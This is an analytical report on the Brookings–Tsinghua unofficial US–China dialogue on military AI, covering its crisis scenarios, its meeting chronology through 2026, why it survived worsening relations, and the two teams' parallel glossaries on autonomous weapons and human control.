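Even a perfect memo would solve only part of the problem. A military may understand exactly how a system could fail and still deploy it early because it thinks being first is worth the risk. The memo writers also do not decide what their armed forces buy. One side can learn from the memos that the other has experts who understand the dangers, but it still has to guess whether the other side's generals listen to them.

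Neither side has published the memos, though the 2020 essays probably reflect some of what was in them. Allen reported that both teams wanted more testing of AI systems and more research into explainable AI. Fu wrote that machines lack common sense and their actions are hard to interpret, which could magnify the risks of a battlefield clash.

General statements like these are fairly safe to share. An account of how a particular targeting system fails would be more informative, but it carries the risk of disclosure that Guest and Williams described. In a reply to Sisson, Kahl has since proposed a compromise in which the two governments would develop a shared classification of failures and incidents, and exchange their principles for testing military AI but not the code.

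### From short hypotheticals to mixed teams

The teams also needed something concrete to discuss. Xiao and Zhu explain that there were few real cases of military AI use to learn from, so the teams invented some. Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, also wanted to get participants away from the prepared positions that people tend to recite in talks between the two countries.

Schneider described the first scenarios as simple and "one-dimensional". They were hypotheticals for the group to talk through, without teams or moves. The first attempt included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, and she remembered wondering whether the group was ready for it. She found that it was, because an invented case let people discuss subjects that would otherwise have been too difficult.

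The earliest scenarios in CISS's notices date from an online round in April 2022, when participants used them to discuss rules for lethal autonomous weapons and ways to reduce risk. Participants accepted that any use of force must comply with international law, but noted that countries may disagree about what compliance means and who is accountable. According to CISS, they concluded that they needed some consensus on rules before they could discuss confidence-building measures.

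Later exercises were closer to games. When the dialogue met in person, Schneider could put Americans and Chinese on the same team and have them deal with an AI-enabled mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war. In Bali in June 2024, for example, she ran a simulation in which participants worked in groups on how to manage a crisis and keep it from escalating, according to CISS. Members of a mixed team have to agree on what to do next, so they have to explain their reasoning to someone from the other country.

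Schneider also wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country was which. Each involves an accident that either side could have caused. If the country at fault were obviously China or the United States, its experts might feel obliged to defend it. Her approach directs attention to the accident, which neither side wants.

The two teams take turns writing the scenarios. Schneider said this was informative in itself, because the team writing a scenario has to decide which dangers it most wants to discuss, and the other team learns what its counterpart fears.

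In public accounts, the organizers have mentioned scenarios about:

- lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that support battlefield decisions (Xiao and Zhu)
- swarms made up of different types of drone, natural disasters and language models (CISS (2023))
- accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-enabled disinformation, and the links between AI and nuclear use (Schneider at the Brookings webinar)
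- AI in command and decision-making systems (CISS)
- threats from non-state actors, and inconsistent behavior by AI systems (CISS)

CISS did not explain what it meant by inconsistent behavior. It may have meant a system that performs well in tests but differently in use, or one that responds differently to near-identical situations.

Not every round includes a scenario exercise. CISS mentioned none in its notices of rounds 11 and 14. But the teams did plan a scenario working group alongside the one on terminology. According to CISS, the group was to simulate typical military uses of AI, derive rules and emergency procedures, agree on principles for designing scenarios, and turn the results into a comprehensive publication. No such publication appears to have come out. When Xiao and colleagues summarized the project's output in June 2026, they mentioned project reports and terminology reports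 but no collection of scenarios.

### An illustrative scenario

The following example is illustrative, and nothing suggests that the dialogue has used it. It starts with a military AI system misidentifying a civilian ship, a danger that Chinese and European experts considered in CISS's separate dialogue with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. As in Schneider's scenarios, the countries are unnamed.

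Countries A and B both patrol a disputed stretch of sea. A uses five uncrewed boats. Software classifies nearby vessels and steers the boats, but only a human operator can order them to fire. The developers trained the software mainly on images taken in good weather. One night, in heavy rain, it classifies a fishing boat from B as a military vessel. The uncrewed boats move to block the fishing boat, and one hits and sinks it, although nobody in A ordered a collision.

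A's operators can see only that their boats have intercepted a vessel the system labels as military, so A announces that it has stopped an intrusion. B's officers watch radar tracks in which five boats turn at the same moment. This looks to them like a planned attack, and A's announcement seems to confirm it. B sends a warship and jams the boats' radio links. A has programmed the boats to return to base if they lose contact, and the shortest route takes them past the warship. Its captain sees five fast boats approaching and has perhaps two minutes to decide whether to shoot. Meanwhile, A takes the jamming as the start of an attack and puts its aircraft on alert.

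Each person in this chain acts sensibly on the information available, yet a classification error still brings the two countries close to a battle. The underlying problem, Xiao wrote in her 2026 report with colleagues, is that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction or unintended escalation from a deliberate attack.

Participants would then look for off-ramps, the points at which someone could have stopped the crisis. Kahl and Sun suggested several measures that would apply here in their replies to Sisson, whose model divides such a crisis into phases:

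- **Advance notice.** Kahl proposed that each country notify the other of exercises with drone swarms and similar systems. If A had gone further and explained how its boats behave when they lose contact, the captain would have had an innocent explanation for their approach. But A has a reason to keep this quiet, since B would also learn that it can send the boats home by jamming them.
- **A standard message about malfunctions.** Kahl wanted agreed procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects. A could tell B that it suspects a fault and is stopping its boats. It can do so only once its own operators doubt what the system is telling them, which may take longer than two minutes.
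- **A way to check the message.** B might suspect that A is lying, or that somebody has faked the call with AI. Kahl suggested protocols for verifying voice and text messages. Sun wanted crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing a real failure from a hostile act.
- **Human authorization.** Kahl proposed a mutual pledge that a person must approve any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two militaries.

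The last measure would prevent the boats from firing on their own, but in this example people control every weapon throughout, and the captain may still shoot. Human control gives someone a chance to stop and think, but it helps only if that person has time and reliable information. In their *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue recommend slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, which would address the lack of time more directly.

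### What participants say they learned

Lu, who took part in several exercises, said at the webinar that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve what a system does. Participants didn't want events to get out of control and couldn't be sure how an AI system would behave. He came to think that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainty that can lead to escalation. Xiao and Zhu also report that experts on both sides emphasized the role of people in managing a crisis.

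This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the exercises changed anyone's mind. According to Fu and Allen, the teams had already agreed by 2020 that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. That principle is also easy to agree on in discussion. Sun wrote in his reply to Sisson that in many systems nominally under human control, the person often only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. An exercise would test the principle better if it forced players to choose between waiting for human approval and saving a ship.

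Schneider also said that the exercises had shown where the two sides disagreed or misunderstood each other, and that differences between the scenarios each team proposed revealed a lot about where it saw the greatest dangers. This may be the most useful result of the exercises, because a government that knows what its rival fears can avoid alarming it by accident. But Schneider did not say what the differences were, and the list of subjects is little help because the organizers rarely say which team wrote which scenario.

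### Limits as evidence

Outsiders cannot check these accounts because the hosts have not published the scenarios, the players' choices or a record of the discussions, and everyone who describes the exercises helped to run them or took part. Hass said on the Brookings podcast that some meetings feel as if they make no progress, but outsiders cannot tell which meetings or exercises he meant.

Fuller records would still not show how Washington and Beijing would behave in a crisis. The players are experts who chose to join a dialogue about reducing risk, and many have known each other for years. They do not answer to voters or a party leadership, they can spend an afternoon on a decision, and nobody dies if they are wrong. The mixed teams make the games even less like a real crisis, in which Americans and Chinese would be in separate rooms with different information, guessing at each other's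 motives. Playing on a mixed team helps participants learn how a counterpart thinks, but it does little to show whether two opposing teams would misread each other.

Schneider said the aim of the games was to understand the most dangerous possibilities and find ways to avoid them, not to "prognosticate the future." The organizers' public accounts contain no evidence on how well such games predict what leaders do. Sun noted that there is too little data on real failures of military AI to estimate how likely they are, and he warned that simulations will always miss some possible futures. The teams wrote scenarios because real cases were scarce, and that scarcity also makes it hard to check whether the scenarios are realistic.

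The hosts could at least let outsiders judge the quality of the exercises with Brookings by publishing a summary of what the teams considered plausible and where they had difficulty. CISS published a similar summary of the China–Europe dialogue, which briefly described two scenarios and participants' main concerns without attributing views to anyone.

Sun has proposed the more ambitious step of holding joint crisis simulations to reduce suspicion among the major powers. If serving officials took part, the players would include people who might have to handle a real incident. But they would also show their rivals how they make decisions under pressure, and neither government could easily disown what its officials did in the game.

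## The meetings since 2019 and how they survived worsening relations

The two teams held 14 rounds between October 2019 and February 2026. They kept meeting while their governments stopped most military talks for more than a year and later came close to shutting down trade with each other. The rounds were less regular than the organizers have sometimes suggested.

Most of the chronology below comes from CISS, which posts a short notice after most rounds. Brookings writes less about individual meetings, but it is the source for the exact date of round 9.

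| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 23, 2019 | Beijing | Off-limits targets, human oversight, training data, international norms |
| 2 | February 14, 2020 | Munich | Same subjects as round 1 |
| 3 | October 26–27, 2020 | Online | Same subjects, plus crisis management |
| 4 | April 20, 2021 | Online | No public agenda |
| 5 | October 30, 2021 | Online | Definitions of military AI terms; escalation scenarios |
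| 6 | April 7, 2022 | Online | Lethal autonomous weapons; confidence-building measures; testing |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Unknown | Creation of a terminology group; otherwise unknown |
| 8 | September 29, 2023 | Milan | Terminology; drone swarms, natural disasters and language models; AI governance |
| 9 | February 18, 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | June 16–17, 2024 | Bali | Terminology; AI companies; the official US–China talks; crisis simulation |
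| 11 | October 7, 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI; disinformation |
| 12 | February 13–14, 2025 | Munich | Risk terms; risk tiering; AI in command systems |
| 13 | November 15–16, 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiering; loss of control; non-state actors; AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 11–12, 2026 | Munich | Loss of control; AI alignment; misuse by non-state actors; nuclear and biological security |

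### Missing and conflicting records

CISS has given two dates for round 3. On October 30, 2020, CISS (2020) reported that the meeting had taken place on October 26 and 27, Beijing time. A year later, in its notice of round 5, CISS gave the date as October 31, and it repeated that date after round 6. October 31 can't be right, because CISS had already reported on the meeting the day before.

For round 4, CISS gives a date and the online format, but neither host seems to have published the agenda.

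Round 7 is the worst documented. Neither host appears to have published a notice of it in English or Chinese, so its exact date, place and most of its agenda are unknown. The main evidence is a report CISS posted on August 14, 2023, about a terminology working group that first met, by video, on an August 10. According to CISS, the teams had set up the group at round 7, so that round must have taken place after round 6 in April 2022 and before August 2023.

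*The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), CISS's interim report, says that experts had proposed more than 100 terms between them "as of February 2023". The year is probably a misprint for 2024, because the terminology group was still holding a preliminary discussion of its framework in August 2023. If 2023 were correct, and the work had begun with that group, round 7 would have to be earlier still.

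Round 14 is the latest with a public notice. The total was still 14 in June 2026, and neither host appears to have announced another round since. CISS has usually posted a notice four days to three weeks after a meeting, so a meeting in the summer of 2026 would probably have become public by the autumn. Round 7 had no public notice, however, so an unannounced meeting is possible.

### Did the teams meet twice a year?

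In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams had kept up "a rhythm of two dialogues per year" even when relations were at their lowest. This is about right on average. The mean gap between the nine rounds held by then was six and a half months, and the mean for all 14 is a little under six months.

The figure of two meetings a year is less accurate for the period when relations were probably at their worst. Only round 7 took place between round 6, on April 7, 2022, and round 8, on September 29, 2023. At two meetings a year, there would have been two rounds in those nearly 18 months. Whenever round 7 was held, the gap before or after it lasted at least nine months or so, and either 2022 or 2023 had only one round. Xiao and Zhu may also have been including smaller meetings, such as those of the terminology group, which the hosts do not count as rounds.

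The pace then picked up, with three rounds in 2024. Another gap of nine months followed round 12 in February 2025, but round 14 came less than three months after round 13, the shortest known interval in the series.

Some of this unevenness comes from the conference calendar. Of the nine rounds known to have met in person, four were in Munich in February, on or close to the dates of the Munich Security Conference. Many former officials and security scholars attend the conference each year, so a meeting there takes less effort to arrange than one in Bali or Dubai. The Munich meetings are therefore weaker evidence of political commitment than the same number of meetings arranged independently of a conference.

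Attendance grew over the same period. CISS counted more than 20 team members at round 5, more than 30 at round 6 and over 40 at round 14. Worsening relations evidently did not drive people away, though these totals don't show how many of the original members were still coming.

### From weapons to loss of control

The early rounds were about weapons. By the third round, the teams had divided into groups to study the four subjects on Allen's list. CISS reported general agreement that humans should supervise any autonomous decision throughout, and that the two countries should work together on a crisis management mechanism for AI.

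The teams gave more detail that December, when they presented their first results at a public session. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua who then led the Chinese team, argued that developers should build the basic rules of international law into the design of AI-enabled weapons, according to CISS (2020). Chinese experts also suggested a "traffic light" rule for data collection, which would prohibit attacks on civilian targets and restrict AI-enabled weapons to fully identified military targets. CISS did not explain how a military would apply the rule to a target that is only probably military, which is the main difficulty.

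One of the project members at that session was Hao Yinghao, a senior engineer at an academy of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. At least one engineer from Chinese industry therefore took part in the dialogue's early phase, but CISS has not named any Chinese company employees in its notices of recent rounds.

Rounds 5 and 6 still focused mainly on weapons but were more practical. At round 5, participants compared definitions and worked through five invented cases of escalation, the earliest scenarios CISS has reported. Both sides concluded that AI-enabled weapons need safety mechanisms at every stage from development to use. At round 6, in April 2022, they discussed how to test AI systems before a military deploys them, looking at technical, legal and ethical standards.

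The dialogue first covered language models at round 8 in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sellitto of Anthropic chaired the session that covered them, so he was already taking part nine months before the Bali round. That month the teams also agreed to add international AI governance to the program. According to CISS (2023), Chinese experts who had reviewed the first seven rounds thought the subject had become important enough to include, now that the United Nations and the major powers were working on it.

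Dong, who joined the terminology group at about this time, recalled at Brookings in 2025 that everyone was talking about AI risk by then, but it was unclear which risks they meant. Some were older cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. She thought the experts needed to separate these from new dangers.

At round 11 the teams began to do this for advanced AI, with a session on catastrophic risks, including those that might arise in an armed conflict. At round 12 they exchanged 20 risk-related terms, including "existential risk", and each side defined nine of them, as CISS explained in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They also began to sort risks into levels and continued doing so through the next two rounds.

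The three subjects that now stand out entered the dialogue at different speeds:

- **Non-state actors.** This was an early concern. In 2020 Fu and Allen both mentioned the danger that hackers or other groups would get hold of military AI. It moved from a passing worry to the subject of a scenario exercise at round 13 and one of the three main topics at round 14.
- **Biological risk.** The subject came later. In its April 2024 commentary, Brookings suggested that the two governments discuss AI systems that could help someone develop and release a dangerous pathogen. CISS first listed biological security among the subjects of a round in February 2026.
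- **Loss of control.** CISS first used the term for part of a round's agenda at round 13. At round 14 the experts also exchanged views on alignment strategies that might prevent it.

Technical progress explains much of the change. When the dialogue began, few non-specialists expected a general-purpose model that could help an amateur with biology. Xiao wrote in June 2026 that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Opinion in China has also changed. At the 2025 webinar, Hass said that Chinese participants had been more skeptical than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across most tasks. Lu said he did not think current methods would lead to it. In September 2026, Xiao pointed out that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Zhipu AI, two leading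 Chinese AI companies, had recently discussed AGI in public.

But politics may have pushed the agenda in the same direction. A country gives something up when it accepts a limit on weapons, and each side must worry that the other will cheat, while a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen threatens both countries. Xiao and Zhu wrote in 2024 that consensus might be easier to reach on broader governance than on military matters. In the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun recommended that on military issues the two countries build on principles they already share and not rush into substantive talks.

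The shift could therefore be a sign of progress, avoidance or both. The teams have not dropped military subjects. At round 12 they ran an exercise on AI in command systems, and at round 13 they discussed AI and nuclear weapons. But CISS's notices of the last few rounds contain little about which targets and places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, one of the four original subjects. There is no public explanation of whether the teams settled that question, gave up on it or stopped mentioning it.

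### The pandemic and the online rounds

Round 2 took place in Munich on February 14, 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in China. The United States had by then barred most foreign travelers who had recently been there, so meeting in Washington would have been difficult.

The next meeting was held online more than eight months later. The teams then met at the most regular intervals of the whole series, with rounds 4, 5 and 6 each coming between five and six and a half months after the one before. This is a little surprising, since relations were poor and nobody could travel. It was probably because a video call is cheap and takes only a few hours.

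In the online meetings, participants could not talk privately over dinner or sit on mixed teams in a crisis game. If round 7 was also online, the teams went more than three and a half years without meeting in person, from February 2020 to September 2023.

### The freeze of 2022 and 2023

Relations worsened sharply after round 6. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. China responded by canceling three regular defense meetings, including talks between senior military commanders. In October, the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The following February, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and the US secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing.

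CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), published a month after the balloon incident, cited it as a sign of how fragile relations were and how easily an accident could lead to miscalculation. The paper called on the two countries to go beyond separate national statements and develop shared confidence-building measures for military AI. The experts at round 6 had discussed such measures the previous spring.

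All three shocks fall within the period when round 7 could have taken place, but its exact date is unknown. The teams may have met before Pelosi's trip, soon after the military talks stopped, or after the balloon incident. The public evidence therefore does not show whether the dialogue stalled or continued undisturbed in these months.

The best evidence that the dialogue could function during a political freeze comes from the summer and autumn of 2023. The terminology group met by video on August 10 and September 19, and round 8 took place in person in Milan on September 29, with members of a PLA university taking part. China did not agree to reopen the military channels until Biden and Xi met in California that November, so at least one full round went ahead while the two militaries' regular talks were suspended.

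The reason for holding only one round between April 2022 and late September 2023 is less clear. The political shocks are an obvious possible cause, but there are others. Allen, who had chaired the American side since the start, left Brookings in June 2022, two months after round 6. Until January 2023, China required people returning from abroad to quarantine, which discouraged foreign travel. Kahl, who took over the American team, was still at the Pentagon for the first half of 2023. Any of these three could have delayed a meeting even if relations had been good.

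Dong recalled that substantive dialogue had become "increasingly difficult" at some point in the first five years. She said that talking about terms gave the two sides "conceptual meeting points" because they could study how each understood AI without having to agree. The creation of the terminology group during this period fits her account. But the teams were already comparing definitions in October 2021, before any of the three shocks, so the interest in terminology was not just a way to avoid more contentious subjects.

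### The trade conflict of 2025

Round 12 opened on February 13, 2025, nine days after the first of the Trump administration's new tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. By April each country had raised tariffs on the other's goods above 100 percent, and China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals required for many advanced products. A truce in May lowered the tariffs, but the dispute escalated again in October. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and Round 13 began in Dubai 16 days later.

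In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group compared that year's escalation to repeated games of chicken. She wrote that each government had come to recognize how much economic pain the other could still cause. She thought this had led to a tactical truce, which would probably keep relations fairly stable for the rest of 2026.

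The nine-month gap between rounds 12 and 13 coincided closely with the trade conflict, but the evidence does not show that the conflict caused it. Neither host has said that it postponed or canceled a meeting. A new administration had taken office in Washington in January, and the teams may have wanted to see what its AI policy would be. They could also have met online, as they had during the pandemic, and there is no public explanation of why they did not.

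The joint rounds paused for most of 2025, but CISS was still able to talk to Americans and continued its wider work. It published the first part of its new glossary research in March and held its online dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment in April, when tariffs were near their peak.

### Why the talks continued

Nearly every explanation for the dialogue's survival comes from people who run it or take part in it, and no independent study seems to have tested these accounts. The explanations are plausible, but some explain more than others.

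Edelman made the simplest point, that the two countries have interests in common even though they don't trust each other, and Brookings repeated it in its summary of the podcast. Each country fears that AI could help start a war that neither wants, or give a terrorist group a dangerous weapon, and each needs the other's help to reduce those risks. Edelman compared this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow sometimes discussed security despite their hostility.

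The wish to avoid an accidental war explains why people wanted to talk, but not why the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting when their governments did not. The two governments shared that interest, yet they held one official meeting on AI in May 2024 and then, as Xiao noted in September 2026, no formal talks on the subject for two years. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met five times between June 2024 and February 2026.

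Xiao cited three factors at the 2025 webinar. First, both teams considered the subject extremely important, especially in the military field. Second, both believed that the two countries must not misunderstand each other about it and that scholars should do preparatory work while their governments were not ready. Third, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after what she called ten years of difficult discussion, and this encouraged the teams to think that China and the United States could produce one on AI.

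The nuclear glossary is the weakest of these explanations for the dialogue's survival. It may well have kept people working on definitions, but it has little to do with whether they could meet. The division of labor between scholars and governments is more persuasive because the two kinds of talks really do differ. China suspended its military channels partly to show its anger visibly. Stopping an unofficial dialogue would have sent a much weaker signal, since both governments already said that the participants did not speak for them.

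The choice of venue may have helped a little. Meeting in a third country spares each side the political awkwardness of hosting the other, and participants can avoid applying for a visa to a rival country. The teams have met in Beijing only once and never in the United States. But other unofficial dialogues have continued to meet in both countries, so this one did not need neutral ground to survive.

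Meserole considered personal ties an advantage once the meetings moved online, and such ties would explain the regular rounds of 2021 well enough. They explain less about later years, because several leading people changed. Li Bin led the Chinese team in 2020, but Zhu Qichao was leading it by October 2021. Kahl replaced Allen, and Dong joined in 2023. Others stayed involved, including Fu, Xiao, Hass and Meserole. Tom Stefanick of Brookings spoke at the public session in December 2020 and ran the exercise at round 12.

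Private funding removed another obstacle. A government cannot cut the budget of a dialogue it doesn't pay for, and a foundation can keep funding talks with a rival when public funding would be unpopular. CISS listed Minderoo, whose support Kahl called essential, as a co-host of round 8, and Forrest gave closing remarks at round 12. But depending on one donor is risky, because the meetings could end for reasons that have nothing to do with US–China relations.

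The participants say much less about permission. Tsinghua is a state university, and Zhu, who led the Chinese team for a time and helped close round 8, worked for a PLA university. He could hardly have kept attending if his superiors had objected. Xiao and her co-author, Zhu Rongsheng, also mention official observers and reports to both governments. Most likely, neither government found the talks troublesome enough to stop, and at least some officials found them useful. An unofficial dialogue may not need more active support than that.

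### What the organizers admit

Xiao and Zhu wrote that discussions "progressed haltingly" from 2019 to 2024 because of growing strategic differences and declining trust. At the webinar, Xiao said that it became harder to hold dialogues as more sanctions came out.

She did not explain how. Sanctions on a participant's employer could make an American expert more cautious, and new export controls could make Chinese participants doubt that cooperation was worthwhile. Fierce technological competition also affected the content of the talks. Xiao said it had made the prospects for confidence-building measures less certain.

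Experts in another series, the digital economy dialogue that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs with a Chinese partner, described the same pressure from an economic angle. After meeting in Suzhou in December 2023, they wrote that weakening trust had led both countries to put national security first and, increasingly, to treat economic security as part of it. They warned that pursuing ever greater technological self-sufficiency would bring diminishing security benefits and harm companies.

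Hass called the dialogue's progress "very jagged", with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve little. If he is right, the number of rounds is a poor measure of how well the dialogue survived. A team can keep meeting without making progress, and a nine-month gap may matter less than what happens at the next meeting.

### How unusual was this?

The dialogue proved more durable than the official channels it most resembles. China canceled military talks in August 2022, and they did not resume for more than a year. The official AI talks lapsed after one meeting. The dialogue's survival looks fairly ordinary, though, compared with that of other unofficial dialogues.

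The digital economy dialogue met in Suzhou in December 2023, in Washington in October 2024 and in Beijing in October 2025. The Washington meeting, its seventh, opened on October 7, the same day that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Venice. In Beijing, the participants described the U.S.-China relationship as a changing mixture of interdependence, competition, cooperation and rivalry, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026).

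A closer comparison is the Track II Strategic Security Dialogue, which the same American committee runs with the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies. This series is older than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and held its 15th annual meeting in the Chinese province of Guizhou from October 20 to 22, 2025, just before the trade truce in Busan. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reported that participants discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea and relations between the two militaries, subjects at least as sensitive as AI. The Americans then went to Beijing, where they met a senior vice foreign minister and representatives of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

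Other dialogues also continued. CPIFA's AI dialogue met by video in February 2025, two weeks after round 12. The Chinese think tank Grandview Institute and the British mediation group Inter Mediate organized a third US–China dialogue on strategic security in Beijing, which covered AI's effect on nuclear security, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported it. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that a Track 1.5 series that started in 2023 held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with the Asia Society among the American participants.

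The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue stands out more for its pace and subject. It has averaged about two rounds a year, while the digital economy and strategic security series each meet about once. The teams have spent much of that time on military AI, and the Chinese team has included staff from PLA universities, so they had more reason than most to stop meeting when the military talks ended.

These comparisons are biased toward dialogues that survived, and the bias is difficult to remove. Organizers announce a 14th or 15th meeting, but they rarely announce that a dialogue has ended. The series that collapsed in 2022 or 2025 are therefore much harder to find, and without them nobody can say how often dialogues normally survived.

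## The two glossaries

The dialogue's most concrete product is a pair of glossaries of AI terms for discussions of war and security. The American experts wrote one and the Chinese experts wrote the other. They cover mostly the same terms, but the two teams did not agree on common definitions, and some of the differences are large enough to matter in an arms control negotiation.

### Why the teams wrote two texts

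Kahl said at the Brookings webinar that participants noticed early on that they had no shared set of definitions, which kept them from understanding each other's views precisely. Each side explained what it meant by each term, in what Brookings (2024) calls "parallel glossaries", rather than negotiating shared definitions.

A good argument for having two separate definitions is that they keep the disagreement visible. Negotiators who can't agree on a definition often settle for wording vague enough to suit both sides, and the disagreement returns when somebody has to apply the text. Hass told the webinar that the dialogue was not an attempt to find the lowest common denominator.

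The reason was probably also practical, since both teams drew on official documents and neither had the authority to bargain over its government's wording.

Xiao cited the five nuclear powers' 2022 glossary as a precedent, but unlike the dialogue's two glossaries, it was a single text that governments negotiated. At the webinar she spoke of reaching some consensus on a "joint glossary", which suggests at least some people on the Chinese side had hoped for one text.

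The teams can't have got the idea from the 2022 publication, because they were already comparing definitions in 2021. They could have got it from the earlier version that the five powers published in 2015, although Xiao did not mention it. The timing fits better if the 2022 publication inspired the terminology working group, which the teams created at round 7.

### How the working group wrote them

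At the group's first meeting, in August 2023, the experts discussed a framework and a table of contents. According to CISS (2023), they agreed that each side would then give its own explanation of specific entries and that the two sides would consult regularly.

The published texts fit this method. They have the same five main headings in the same order: weapons, platforms, technologies, action and control, and the human–machine relationship. Each has 26 entries under those headings, although only the Chinese experts numbered theirs.

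Some of the headings suit one side better than the other. The Chinese experts had no exact equivalent for "chain of command", so CISS defines the nearest Chinese concept, "command relationship". "Decision point" is an American term for a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision, but the Chinese experts' entry describes how a commander decides what the troops should do. The Americans had the reverse problem with "chain of decision", a heading whose listed steps include "task termination" and "task reset". They listed four terms from US targeting doctrine under it and did not define termination or reset.

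### Releases and counts

The two sides have released their texts in three stages, on the same day or within a week of each other.

| Stage | US glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| First glossary | August 30, 2024 (26 entries) | August 30, 2024 (26 entries) |
| Risk terms | March 15, 2025 (nine terms) | March 22, 2025 (nine terms) |
| Loss of control | January 20, 2026 | January 20, 2026 |

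The nine American risk terms are catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", strategic stability and dual-use technology. They came out a month after round 12. The Chinese entry on loss of control is dated December 28, 2025, but CISS posted it on January 20, the day the American one appeared.

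In April 2024, four months before the first glossary came out, Xiao and Zhu wrote that the working group had reached "consensus on 25 terms", which differs from the published count. The teams most likely added an entry or split one before publication, but neither host has said so.

The word "consensus" is more misleading than the number, because the two sides' published definitions differ in nearly every entry. They can only have agreed on which terms to include, or perhaps that each side had explained itself adequately.

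The two glossaries share headings but not definitions, though press coverage described them as a single glossary. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report on the Brookings webinar, reported Kahl as saying that the dialogue had developed a "shared glossary", and added that it gave experts from both countries a common framework. Kahl had actually said that the teams worked together to build "a glossary", which is loose but does not claim shared definitions. Forrest went further at the same event, calling it a "common glossary" and crediting it with helping to bring about the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons.

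### Autonomous weapons

The American experts use the definition of an autonomous weapon system in a Pentagon directive of January 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. It therefore includes some weapons that navies have used for decades, such as automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

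The Chinese experts do not offer a comparable test. Their entry on autonomous weapons quotes China's 2022 paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics, which the table compares with the American test.

| Characteristic | US test for an autonomous weapon | China's "unacceptable" class |
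|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Irrelevant | Carries enough force to kill |
| Full autonomy | Needs no operator to select and engage targets after activation | No human intervention or control at any point in the mission |
| No means of termination | Irrelevant; a weapon that an operator can override still counts | Nobody can stop it after activation |
| Indiscriminate killing | Irrelevant | Kills regardless of conditions, setting or target |
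| Self-evolution | Irrelevant | Learns on its own and expands its functions beyond what people predicted |

The Pentagon's definition is meant to identify weapons that need special rules, while the Chinese one is meant to identify weapons that nobody should have. One of the Pentagon's rules is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Comparing the two definitions directly is therefore a little unfair, but diplomats would have to do so if the two countries ever discussed a limit on "autonomous weapons".

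Suppose a crew launches a small flying munition over a battlefield to look for enemy radars. It detects radio signals and compares them with a fixed list. When it finds a match, it dives onto the radar and explodes, without needing human approval. The crew can call it back until it begins the dive.

The munition is autonomous under the American definition, even with a recall button, because it chooses and attacks its own targets after launch. It has one of the five characteristics of China's unacceptable class, lethality, since radars have crews. It lacks the other four. People keep some control during the flight and can end the mission. The munition attacks only the radars on its list, and the list does not change by itself. China's paper requires all five characteristics, so missing even one would put the munition outside the class.

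Without the recall button, nobody can stop the munition after launch or control it in flight, so it has three of the five characteristics. It is still not unacceptable, because it is neither indiscriminate nor able to teach itself new functions. It doesn't seem to be acceptable either, because CISS says an acceptable weapon always remains under human control and lets people intervene at any time. CISS's Chinese-language text is a little stricter, requiring that people be able to halt the weapon at any time. The munition therefore seems to fit neither of the two classes that China's paper proposes. Even with a recall button, it may not be acceptable, because the crew can't call it back once the dive has begun.

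China's unacceptable class is very small. Few commanders would want a weapon that kills at random, can't be stopped and changes in ways its makers did not foresee, so banning it would barely constrain a military. A supporter of the Chinese approach could reply that a narrow ban every country accepts is better than a broad one the major powers reject. The Chinese entry warns that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defenses, and it points out that autonomy outside the "killing chain", for example in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern.

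### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons is about whether people keep "meaningful human control" over them. The American experts take their definition from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. It has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
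- The weapon's designers and testers, and those who train its operators, have made effective control possible.

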